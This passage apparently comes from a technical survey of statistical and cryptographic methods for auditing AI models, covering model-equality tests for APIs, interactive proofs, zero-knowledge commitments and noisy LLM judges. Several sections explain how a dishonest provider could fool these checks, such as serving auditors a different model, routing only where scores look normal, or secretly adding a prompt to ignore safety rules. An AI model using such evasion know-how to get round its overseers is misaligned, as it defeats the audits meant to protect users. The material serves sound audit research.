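
In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the wanted answer and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies its table of answers by this list without decrypting it. The auditor then decrypts the product, which contains only the wanted answer. With a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, this exchange took about one millisecond, excluding preparation.

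The provider now has to falsify answers across the whole of C. Let N_min be the size of the smaller group in C, and n_min its size in the random sample. The main theorem shows that the provider passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it can reduce the gap in C by making

(true gap − permitted gap + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min

well-chosen changes. The square root is a safety margin, because a random sample may show a larger gap than C does. Godinot and colleagues present this as the number of changes that the protocol forces on a provider. But the theorem proves only that this many are enough, and a provider may get by with fewer.

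A larger candidate set also helps less than the formula suggests. The number of false answers grows with N, but a canary's chance of exposing one depends on the share of answers that are false. If C and the sample have the same mix of groups, that share doesn't change as C grows, and only the safety margin increases it.

For the loan classifier, let C contain 5,000 applicants from each group, and suppose the auditor reads the answers for 500 from each. A sample of this size overstates the gap by more than about 5 points one time in twenty. To pass with 95 percent probability, the provider must therefore reduce the gap in C from 15 points to about 5, which takes 500 false answers out of 10,000, or 5 percent. If the provider knew which answers the auditor would read, it would need to falsify only 2.5 percent of them. With 50 perfect canaries, the higher share of false answers raises the chance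 of detection from 72 to 92 percent. Reading more answers makes the sample more precise, which reduces the margin the provider needs and therefore the protocol's advantage.

The published evaluation covers seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with a provider that wants to hide half its gap. The detection rates below are for three of those combinations, using 50 canaries that each have an 80 percent chance of going unrecognised.

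| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary audit | R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Godinot and colleagues calculated these rates from their formulas rather than observing them in simulated audits. The rates roughly double because of how the comparison is set up. In all seven cases, the safety margin is larger than the permitted gap, so the provider in the calculation removes its whole gap instead of half of it.

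A provider that wants only the 80 percent chance of passing assumed in the evaluation needs fewer false answers. For race in COMPAS, a normal approximation gives about 94 instead of the 156 in the evaluation. The detection rate would then be about 75 percent, not much better than the 68 percent of an ordinary audit.

The protocol can't detect a lie without canaries. The digest proves only that the provider hasn't changed its answers, and those answers may have been false from the start. The candidate set must also represent the inputs that users send. In the Twitter data, the smaller group makes up 8 percent of the set, so a few false answers can hide the gap, and even 50 canaries rarely detect a false answer.

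### Testing which language model an API serves

Most chatbot prompts have no single correct answer that an auditor could use as a label. But an auditor with a trusted copy of the model can check whether the provider's API (the interface through which programs query the model) gives the same kind of answers. Providers have a commercial reason to serve a different version, because they can cut costs by quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer bits). Quantizing can change the model's behaviour.

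Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of answers to the same prompts, one from the API and one from the reference. For two answers to a prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token. Let K(ref, API) be the average count for pairs with one answer from each source, and define K(ref, ref) and K(API, API) in the same way for pairs from one source. The statistic, a version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

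K(ref, ref) + K(API, API) − 2 K(ref, API)

If the two sources are the same model, the statistic is zero on average. To decide how large a value is suspicious, the auditor repeatedly draws both samples from the reference and sees how much the statistic varies by chance. The method needs only sampled answers from the reference, not its internal probabilities, so an auditor can also compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones.

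The test had a median power of 77 percent against quantized and watermarked models, using 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Commercial APIs often return plain text instead of tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters, which makes the test weaker. The table shows the test's power when it compares characters and an API is advertised as serving Meta's Llama-3.1 8B.

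| What the API really serves | Power |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini or OLMo 7B | 100% |
| The same model with 4-bit weights | 100% |
| The previous version, Llama-3 8B | 76% |
| The larger Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| The same model with 8-bit weights | 7% |

The last figure is barely above the false alarm rate. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models. The test flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

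The statistic compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss some differences however many answers the auditor collects. Suppose one model answers "always refuse" or "never comply", each half the time, and another answers "always comply" or "never refuse", also each half the time. Each word appears at the same position equally often in both models' answers, so the statistic is zero on average, even though the answers have opposite meanings.

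### One answer per prompt

A provider can also easily notice an auditor asking the same question ten times. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and send each one to the API only once. The auditor also draws 100 answers to each prompt from the reference model. Every answer gets a score for how unlikely it is under the reference model. To compute the score, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens by probability at each position, and the auditor averages the logarithms of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.

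The auditor then finds the API answer's percentile among the 100 reference scores. If the API serves the reference model, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread. For n prompts, with r₁ the smallest percentile and r_n the largest, it is

1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

The test used 100 answers from the API and 10,000 from the reference model. It also needs the reference model's next-token probabilities, so the auditor has to run a full copy of the model. This limits the method to models with public weights.

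Zhu and colleagues varied the share of queries that a provider sends to a substitute model from zero to 100 percent, and averaged the test's power over all shares. A useless test would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the new test scored between 0.39 and 0.64, and an MMD test with the same number of API answers scored between 0.21 and 0.63. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions. When the provider secretly added a prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, the new test scored at least 0.86, so it failed mainly when the provider added the prompt to a small share of queries.

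The paper doesn't try the test against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the substitute only for prompts on which its scores look normal.

### Testing for a shift in one behaviour

An auditor may not mind that a model's style has changed as long as it hasn't become more toxic. The sequential test by Richter and colleagues therefore compares only scores for a chosen behaviour, which an automatic judge gives each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Let b be the certified model's score on a prompt and b′ the current model's. As in the betting test for violation rates, the auditor keeps a stake, and after each prompt multiplies it by

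(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here ε is the shift that the auditor tolerates, and φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier scores to make the stake grow as fast as possible. The distance between the two models is the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) over all permitted networks. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the chance of a false alarm at a stake of 20 is again at most 5 percent.

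The auditor needs the certified model's answers to the same prompts, but not its weights. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time. Versions that had changed more took fewer prompts to detect. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent. Richter and colleagues caution that the test isn't designed to detect changes confined to a few inputs, such as a planted trigger.

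### The same model can still break the rule

None of these tests checks whether a model obeys a rule. If the reference chatbot leaks an address in 1 percent of its answers, an exact copy leaks just as often and passes as the same model. If the provider adds a filter that removes addresses, the chatbot becomes more compliant, but a sensitive test will flag it as different. The auditor therefore has to check the reference model's compliance separately.

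Even then, the result carries over only as far as the two models agree. If the reference's violation rate is at most p, and the total variation distance between the two models' answers averages at most s over the same prompts, the API's violation rate is at most p + s. A test that raises no alarm doesn't provide a value for s, because the null hypothesis in all three tests is that the models are the same or nearly so. If a provider sends one prompt in 1,000 to a model that always leaks, Su and colleagues' limit implies that this routing raises the chance of an alarm by at most 10 percentage points in any test with 100 independent queries.

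A dishonest provider that recognises the test prompts can still answer them from the reference model and serve users something else. Prompts that look like ordinary traffic make this harder. If the model's weights are private, the auditor may only be able to compare the API's answers with its earlier ones, which the provider could also have falsified.

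## Proofs, commitments and deeper access supplied by the provider

An auditor can use a provider's help without trusting the provider, as long as checking the help takes less work than auditing without it. The provider has more data and computing power than the auditor, and it usually wants its model certified. Computer scientists study such arrangements as interactive proofs, in which a prover (here the provider) tries to convince a verifier (the auditor) of a claim. The verifier must, with high probability, accept a true claim from an honest prover and reject a false claim from any prover, however powerful or dishonest.

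### Proving that no much better model exists

Suppose a rule requires the loan classifier to be about as accurate as the best classifier of its type. Using records of past borrowers, the auditor finds that it misclassifies 14 percent of them. This error rate is easy to measure, but it may be excellent or poor for the model class. Finding the best classifier in the class by training takes on the order of d/ε² records, where d is the class's VC dimension.

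*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) calls the auditor's task PAC verification. With probability at least 1 − δ, the auditor must either reject or end up with a classifier whose error is at most ε above the lowest error in the class. If the auditor knows that some classifier in the class makes no errors, about 1/ε² records are enough, whatever the VC dimension. Otherwise, the lender must prove that every other classifier in the class also makes many errors.

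For income cut-offs, such a proof is short. Suppose 7 percent of all borrowers earned less than $40,000 and repaid, and another 7 percent earned more than $40,000 and defaulted. The auditor can check both figures on a random sample. A cut-off at or above $40,000 refuses everyone in the first group, and a lower one approves everyone in the second, so every cut-off is wrong about at least 7 percent of borrowers. The lender's cut-off of exactly $40,000 is wrong about both groups, so its error is 14 percent, which is at most twice the lowest possible error.

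Suppose the lender sets a separate cut-off in each of d regions. The proof consists of two figures for each region, and checking them one by one would take about as many records as learning the cut-offs. Goldwasser and colleagues instead use a statistical test that compares the whole list of figures with a single sample. Their test needs on the order of √d records, up to logarithmic factors, while learning the cut-offs or estimating the lowest possible error without a prover takes on the order of d.

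For other classes, the provider's help barely reduces the number of records the auditor needs. In one construction, every borrower repays. There are about d² types of borrower, and each classifier in the class refuses exactly half of them. The best classifier refuses the rarest types, so the auditor has to find out which types are rare. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this takes on the order of d records, whatever the provider says, if the accepted classifier must belong to the class. Learning without the provider's help takes about the same number.

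*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) shows that the saving is never more than quadratic in d, because for every class the auditor needs at least on the order of √d/ε² records. Suppose there are d equally common types of borrower, which the class can label in every possible way. If repayment is a coin toss for everyone, all classifiers are equally bad. If each type is instead slightly more likely to repay or slightly more likely to default, a good classifier can use these differences. A dishonest provider in the second case can behave exactly as an honest one would in the first, so only the auditor's own records can expose it. The auditor can detect the differences only from types that appear more than once in those records.

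Mutreja and Shafer also give a protocol that matches this dependence on d for classifiers that approve up to d separate income bands. The auditor needs on the order of √d·ln(1/δ)/ε^2.5 records. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ignoring constants, this is fewer than learning requires only when there are more than about 900 bands. With that many bands, the honest provider's bound is about 80 trillion records, so the protocol is far from practical. Their definition of verification against a named algorithm may be more useful. The auditor checks that a model is about as good as that algorithm's average output, which makes sense for training methods that aren't guaranteed to find the best model.

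A prover can also make queries for an auditor that has only random labelled examples. In another protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the provider makes the queries for the Goldreich–Levin search described earlier. The auditor arranges the queries so that it already knows some of the answers, and checks the provider's replies against them. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops more general tools for such protocols.

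### Certifying a rate with fewer evaluations

Most compliance rules concern a rate rather than the best model in a class. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how to certify the probability that a random input and the model's answer to it satisfy a fixed yes-or-no rule. A violation rate is one such probability, and an auditor can calculate a parity gap from four of them.

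Suppose the provider claims that 80 percent of its chatbot's answers to tax questions are correct, and only an expensive tax adviser can judge them. The auditor must accept the claim if it is within 1 percentage point of the truth and reject it if it is off by more than 3. The difference between these limits, 2 points, is the tolerance gap g. In the simplest protocol:

1. The auditor draws on the order of 1/g² questions and sends them to the provider.
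2. The provider runs the model, has every answer judged and returns all the verdicts.
3. The auditor checks that the average is close to the claim.
4. The auditor has on the order of 1/g randomly chosen answers judged again and rejects if any verdict was false.

If the claim is off by more than 3 points but the average looks right, at least a fraction g/4 of the verdicts must be false, unless the sample is unrepresentative. With the constants from Couteau and colleagues' analysis and a total error probability of 5 percent, the provider evaluates 87,641 answers and the auditor evaluates 736. An auditor working alone would have to evaluate 18,445.

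This saving disappears when the claimed rate is zero. An auditor working alone needs only about 3/g clean answers, by the rule of three, and the provider's help can't reduce that below the order of 1/g. So the protocol helps certify accuracy or a parity gap, but it doesn't help certify that a chatbot almost never leaks an address.

Couteau and colleagues find that the provider's help reduces the number of evaluations, but if the questions come from real users, the auditor still has to collect on the order of 1/g² of them, unless the rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. Interaction with the provider can't reduce this number, because a provider can behave as if it faced a population with a different rate, and only fresh samples reveal the difference.

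If a public program generates the questions from random numbers, the provider and the auditor can produce the same question from the same number, and the auditor needs to generate only about 1/g of them. The random numbers can come from a lottery drawn after the provider has fixed the model. The provider then evaluates one public set of questions, and any number of auditors can check its claims. The set for 20 rules would be only about 1.7 times as large as the set for one, though each rule may need its own judgments. The auditors must still keep secret which questions they will spot-check until the provider has returned its verdicts.

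The resulting certificate covers only generated questions. If the generated and real distributions differ by a total variation distance of τ, a rate can differ between them by up to τ. The error can be far larger for a rate within a small group. Couteau and colleagues bound this error by 2τ/(β − τ), where β is the group's share of the generated data. With β = 10 percent and τ = 1 percent, the bound is 22 percentage points. Their protocols don't measure τ, and estimating it may require a large sample of real questions.

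The spot checks also assume that both sides judge answers alike. If the provider's judge and the auditor's can disagree on up to a fraction κ of answers, an honest provider may fail some checks, so the auditor has to count mismatches instead of rejecting at the first. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for this case works only if g is greater than 2κ. When g is 10 percentage points, the protocol does not work if κ is 5 percent or more, which seems a serious restriction for rules about harm.

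Even below that limit, the protocol may not be worth using. At g = 10 points and κ = 3 percent, the auditor must evaluate 8,221 answers under the protocol's published constants, but would need only 4,612 when working alone. At 5 percent error, the protocol reduces the number of answers the auditor must evaluate only when g is below about 5.6 points. The protocol also certifies the rate according to the provider's judge, and the auditor has to assume that the limit on disagreement holds.

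### Proving which model gave the answer

In these protocols the provider may lie about its evaluations, but the auditor's own queries must reach the real model. A provider can pass every such audit by answering auditors from one model and users from another. Cryptography offers a way to verify that both get answers from the same model.

The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the classifier's weights and some random numbers. The string hides the weights, and the lender can't later find different weights that match it. With each decision, the lender sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that the committed classifier made the decision but reveals nothing else about the weights.

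Suppose the classifier approves an applicant when

w₁ × income + w₂ × debt − t ≥ 0

and the lender commits separately to w₁, w₂ and t. Some commitments allow arithmetic, so that anyone can combine commitments to two numbers into a commitment to their sum. The auditor knows the applicant's income and debt, and can therefore compute a commitment to the applicant's score without learning the score or the weights. To prove an approval, the lender has to show only that the hidden score isn't negative. It commits to the score's binary digits, proves that each one is 0 or 1, and proves that together they give the score. A negative number can't be written this way.

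If the auditor and every applicant receive such proofs for the same commitment, the lender can't use a fairer classifier for the audit. Any update needs a new commitment, so everyone can see that the old certificate no longer applies. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for testing a model's fairness through queries and then certifying individual answers, while keeping each side's sensitive data hidden. Such proofs protect users only if the users or their software check them. If the lender sends proofs to the auditor alone, it can still serve users another model.

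A zero-knowledge proof can sometimes also establish a universal rule. If the lender proves that w₁ isn't negative, a higher income can never turn any applicant's approval into a refusal. The property tester described earlier needed 149 pairs of applications to show only that the classifier was close to obeying this rule. But the lender's proof works because the classifier has a simple form. No comparable shortcut is known for showing that a large language model never leaks an address.

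The proof usually shows only that the provider ran a computation as specified. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a provider can prove it trained a model exactly as promised and still deliver a bad one, for instance because the training data were skewed. Couteau and colleagues object similarly to much of the work on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning, since a provider can still manipulate the result through its choice of data, metrics and settings. A proof that the committed chatbot passed the provider's own test set is therefore weak evidence. The auditor should draw the questions after the provider has committed to the model, so that the usual sampling bounds apply.

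Proof time is also a problem for large models. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM, published in 2024, takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. With one 15-minute proof per answer, an audit of 3,000 answers would take about a month on one machine. Some open models now have about a trillion parameters, 77 times as many. If proof time grew in proportion, each proof would take about 19 hours. However, many of these models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which could reduce that time.

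A provider could avoid having to prove every answer by signing each one and producing proofs only for those that users or auditors later pick at random. If 1 percent of the answers came from another model, checking 299 randomly picked answers would expose the substitution with 95 percent probability.

### Whether auditors need to see inside the model

An auditor could instead ask to inspect the model directly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that serious audits require this. It distinguishes white-box access, which covers the model's weights and internal calculations, from outside-the-box access to materials such as its code, training data and documentation.

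White-box access makes it easier to find violations. An auditor with only queries has to guess which changes to a prompt might make the chatbot leak an address. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes make a leak more likely and try those. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to check for dangerous knowledge that its answers don't normally reveal. According to Cen and Alur, Casper and colleagues also object that queries don't let auditors study a system's components separately or suggest remedies. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation that took part in the work, adds that looking inside a model gives greater confidence in claims about its safety.

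mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a working auditor of algorithms, dismisses much of the paper as academics writing about a practice that mostly happens outside academia. Cen and Alur disagree with it less sharply. They accept that wider access allows deeper audits but hold that queries are enough for many properties.

Cen and Alur mainly worry about the drawbacks of wider access. They note that the more an auditor sees, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. They consider the training procedure the most commercially valuable secret, yet knowing it isn't enough to establish how the finished model behaves. White-box auditing also takes more expertise, and auditors can't design a new procedure for every developer's training process. A test based on queries still works when the developer changes the model's internal design.

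Cen and Alur's examples show why an auditor might still want more than query access. Facebook's ranking system counted an emoji reaction as five times as important as a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. Queries might have revealed the amplification, but the system's stated objective showed the cause. Cen and Alur suggest adding limited access of this kind where it is useful, perhaps with stricter requirements for larger companies.

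The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Seeing a model's internals adds little to an estimate of its violation rate, because the number of random queries needed doesn't depend on them. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case when the task is to find or explain a rare violation.

An auditor with a copy of the weights can run the model privately, so the provider can't recognise the queries or falsify the answers. The auditor can also calculate the exact probability that the model gives a particular reply, even one that would appear only once in a million attempts. But the auditor can't learn from the weights what users will ask, there are far too many prompts to check one by one, and someone still has to judge which replies break the rule. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect something in a model's internal activity, also need enough examples. And unless the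 provider proves that users get the same model, the audit may not apply to the one they use.

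## Which assumptions fail for open-ended language models

The theory of query audits assumes that inputs come from a known distribution, each input has a fixed answer, labels are correct, samples are independent, the model class has limited capacity, and the model stays the same. A chatbot can violate all six, even if the provider is honest. Some guarantees then need only a correction, while others become meaningless.

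### Prompts have no agreed distribution

A lender can estimate its input distribution from past applications, but no comparable dataset covers everything people might type into a chatbot next year.

The chatbot described earlier leaks on one in a million ordinary questions and one in fifty extraction attempts. It therefore leaks about 21 times per million prompts if 0.1 percent of them are extraction attempts, and about 201 times if 1 percent are. An auditor who knows both rates exactly but misjudges the share of extraction attempts could still be wrong about the overall rate by a factor of about ten.

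Benchmarks avoid the problem by fixing a list of prompts. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on such a list from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and note that the two need different estimation methods. Asking each of 500 fixed prompts a thousand times would measure accuracy on the list almost perfectly, but an estimate of accuracy on the wider population would still rest on 500 prompts. That estimate also assumes that the prompts were drawn at random from some population, whereas benchmark developers usually choose or write them.

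A model may not even behave the same way on paraphrases of the listed prompts. In one example from *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused a benchmark prompt but behaved inconsistently when the researchers' software reworded it.

A partial fix is to report a separate rate for each kind of prompt, so that others can weight the rates by how common each kind is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does this for conversations with US adolescents about mental health, using a national survey to estimate how common each risk is. But the survey measures how common each risk is among adolescents, not how often they mention it to a chatbot.

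An auditor can also allow for a limited mismatch between audit and deployment prompts. If no prompt is more than c times as likely in deployment as in the audit, the deployment violation rate is at most c times the audit rate. With c = 10, 3,000 answers without a violation support an upper bound of 1 percent on the deployment rate, instead of 0.1 percent. But if users send prompts that the audit could never have drawn, no finite c satisfies the condition.

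The provider can do better because it has users' real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has a new model continue a random sample of them and counts the misbehaviour. In 11 categories, the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, and this method predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of them. In the 9 categories where the rate changed less, it was the better predictor in only 3. The method also introduces errors because the test environment differs from the real service and an earlier model wrote the first part of each conversation. An outside auditor can use it only if the provider shares the conversations.

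### The same prompt can get different answers

A language model usually picks each next word at random, so every prompt has its own violation probability. An auditor can still estimate the average violation rate by sending each random prompt once. But the randomness causes problems for methods that treat one answer as a permanent fact about an input, such as version spaces, witness sets and the testers for linearity and monotonicity.

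Suppose a language model decides loan applications, and it approves a strong application 90 percent of the time and a weaker one 80 percent. The stronger applicant has the better chance of approval, as the rule requires. But in 8 percent of trials (0.8 × 0.1), the model approves the weaker application and refuses the stronger one. The edge tester would count each of these trials as proof of a violation.

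*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switch between refusing a request and complying with it. The average flip rate was 19.4 percent at temperature 1, an ordinary setting for output randomness, and 7.8 percent at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most likely next word. Classifying prompts by a single answer got 7.6 percent of them wrong, so the paper recommends at least three answers per prompt.

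That advice suits an auditor who wants a verdict on each prompt. For an average rate, the auditor has to divide a budget between new prompts and repeats. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. Let V_b be the variance of the violation probability between prompts, and V_w the average variance between answers to the same prompt. With n prompts and K answers to each, the estimate has variance

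(V_b + V_w/K) / n

For a fixed total of T = nK answers, this equals (K·V_b + V_w)/T, which is smallest at K = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different statistic. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_b = 1/12 and V_w = 1/6. For T = 1,000, this gives the following results.

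| Prompts | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |

Collecting several answers per prompt makes sense when new prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs as much as c answers, the best number of answers per prompt is K = √(c·V_w/V_b), where V_w is the variance within prompts and V_b is the variance between them. In Miller's example, with c = 50, this gives ten answers per prompt.

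If the list of prompts is fixed, the auditor can give more repeats to the prompts whose answers vary most. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes estimating each prompt's standard deviation from a small pilot and dividing the remaining queries in proportion to those estimates. This can fail for rare violations. If a prompt produces a leak in one answer out of ten, a pilot of three answers will contain no leaks 73 percent of the time. The prompt's estimated deviation is then zero, so it gets no more queries. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can make this method less efficient than equal repeats.

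Setting the temperature to zero would reduce the noise, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model under test. If the chatbot has a 10 percent chance of leaking an address on each prompt, its most likely answer may never contain a leak. An audit at temperature zero would then find no leaks, while users at the normal setting would see a leak in about one of every ten answers.

Some rules require that an irrelevant change to a prompt must not affect the answer. To test such a rule, the auditor must compare the distributions of answers to the original and changed prompts. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, draw several answers to each version of the prompt and measure how similar they are within and between versions. They then shuffle the answers between versions to see how large a difference chance would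 produce. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the test detected only 2 to 23 percent of real changes, depending on the model.

### The judge makes mistakes

The sampling formulas assume that every answer has a correct label. In a large audit of a chatbot, the judge who supplies the labels is often another language model. Suppose it catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean answers, and the true violation rate is 0.1 percent. The share of answers it flags is

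0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.09 percent

The flag rate is about eleven times the violation rate, and only one flag in twelve is correct. Collecting more answers would estimate the flag rate more precisely but would not bring it closer to the violation rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For violations, it reads

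violation rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With the exact error rates, this gives back 0.1 percent. But the auditor has to estimate those rates from answers that people have also labelled, and a small error in the false-flag rate is enough to make the result unreliable.

| Assumed false-flag rate | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.32% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
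| 1.2% | below zero |

An error of 0.2 percentage points is twice the quantity the auditor wants to measure.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Write F for the flag rate, a for the false-flag rate, c for the catch rate and p for the violation rate. With n judged answers, and human labels on m₀ clean answers and m₁ violations, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

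[ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − p)²·a(1 − a)/m₀ + p²·c(1 − c)/m₁ ] / (c − a)²

A cheap judge can read enough answers to make the first term negligible, but only human labels reduce the other two. In the example, a standard error of 0.05 percentage points takes about 50,000 human labels, however many answers the judge reads. Without the judge, people could reach the same precision by labelling about 4,000 answers.

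Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive a general condition for when a judge is worth using to certify that a failure rate is below a limit. By their formula, the same judge cuts the number of human labels about fivefold if the true rate is close to a limit of 20 percent. If the limit is 0.1 percent instead, a judge that catches 90 percent of violations helps only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 7 in 10,000 clean answers.

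Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control false certificates in finite samples, but the bound in their theorem includes an extra error of order one over the square root of each sample size. One of those sizes is the number of violations among the human labels. With 1,000 labels and a violation rate of 0.1 percent, that number is about one, so the extra error is of order one and the bound is not useful. They acknowledge that their approximations may be poor for rare failures and suggest exact binomial intervals.

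When violations are rare, it is better to use the judge as a filter. In 10,000 answers, the example judge flags about 109, and people who recheck them will confirm about nine. Rechecking removes the false flags but doesn't find the violations the judge missed. To show directly that fewer than 0.1 percent of unflagged answers are violations, people would have to read 3,000 of them and find none, as many as in an audit with no judge. Testing the judge on known violations takes less work. If it catches 90 out of 100, its catch rate is probably between 82 and 95 percent, so the nine confirmed violations suggest a total of nine to eleven in the sample. But the known violations must be as hard to recognise as the chatbot's own, which is difficult to check for an auditor who has seen hardly any of the chatbot's violations.

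A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two small models' answers to biology questions. The judge's catch rate (the share of correct answers it marked correct) minus its false-flag rate (the share of wrong answers it marked correct) was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, and the second figure is compatible with guessing. Fiedler also found a case in which using the judge's error rates on one model for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. An auditor therefore needs new human labels for each model, at least until the judge's error rates prove stable.

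Different judges also disagree. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge and its interactions with the answer and the judging prompt accounted for 73 percent of the variance in the overall score. Rating more answers doesn't remove the variance that comes from the judge. Using three judges and three wordings of the judging prompt cut the standard error by 49 percent but required nine times as many ratings. Averaging doesn't correct errors that the judges share, such as a kind of leak that all three miss.

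Human labels aren't always a firm standard either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports that its automatic judge agreed with an expert on 77 percent of 30 answers. Most of the judge's failures were on answers where the expert inferred an unstated meaning. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) allows the label "disputed" alongside "safe" and "unsafe". An auditor could report the violation rate twice, counting disputed answers once as compliant and once as violations, but the rule-maker has to decide which rate must meet the limit.

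### Guarantees for the judge

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify a judge's error rate. Their method lets the developer train the judge and certify it on the same labelled answers. This is normally as unsafe as letting a provider train on the audit questions, but a PAC-Bayes bound corrects for it by adding a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the trained judge.

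One method starts from an existing safety judge, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and trains only a tiny update to it. In the smallest version for an 8-billion-parameter judge, the update is one 2-bit number for each of 32 layers plus a 16-bit scale, or 80 bits in all. Eighty bits can describe at most 2^80 judges, so the bound works much like the correction for a provider that picks among many candidate models.

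The method gave informative bounds on all four datasets, the smallest of which had 792 examples. LoRA, a standard way of training small updates to a model, needed at least 800,000 bits on BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labelled answers, and its bounds were vacuous.

The size of the update still adds a lot to the certified error rate. Lamb and colleagues' formula would give a rate of about 8.4 percent for a judge with an 80-bit update that made no mistakes on 792 training examples. The rule of three would give 0.4 percent if the judge made no mistakes on 792 fresh examples. Their method is therefore most useful to a developer who can't spare labelled data for a separate test. An auditor who receives a finished judge should test it on fresh examples.

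On BeaverTails, the best certified upper bounds on the judges' error rates range from 17 to 23 percent. The flag rate can differ from the violation rate by at most the judge's error rate, so bounds this loose are almost useless for checking a violation rate of 0.1 percent. Overall error is also the wrong measure for rare violations, because at that violation rate a judge that labels every answer safe would be wrong only 0.1 percent of the time.

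### Turns and steps are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three assume independent draws. Turns in one conversation share a topic, a user and everything the chatbot has already written, so one leak makes another more likely. Suppose an auditor collects N turns in conversations of m turns each, and any two turns in a conversation have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent turns, so the effective sample size is

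N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 conversations of 10 turns each and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between turns in the same conversation, the 10,000 turns carry as much information as about 1,800 independent ones (10,000/5.5). At a violation rate of 10 percent, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if all the turns were independent.

Miller's method estimates the effect of grouping on the standard error from the data, by adding up how scores vary together within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares this method with a model that assumes the same correlation in every group, and suggests treating disagreement between the two as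 a warning that the groups differ.

Safety benchmarks can have the same problem when they generate many prompts from a few originals. *Who Judges the Judges?* uses 9,415 queries built from 538 base queries and 21 ways of rewriting them. If answers to versions of the same base query had a correlation of 0.5, the whole set would give about as much information as 1,000 independent queries.

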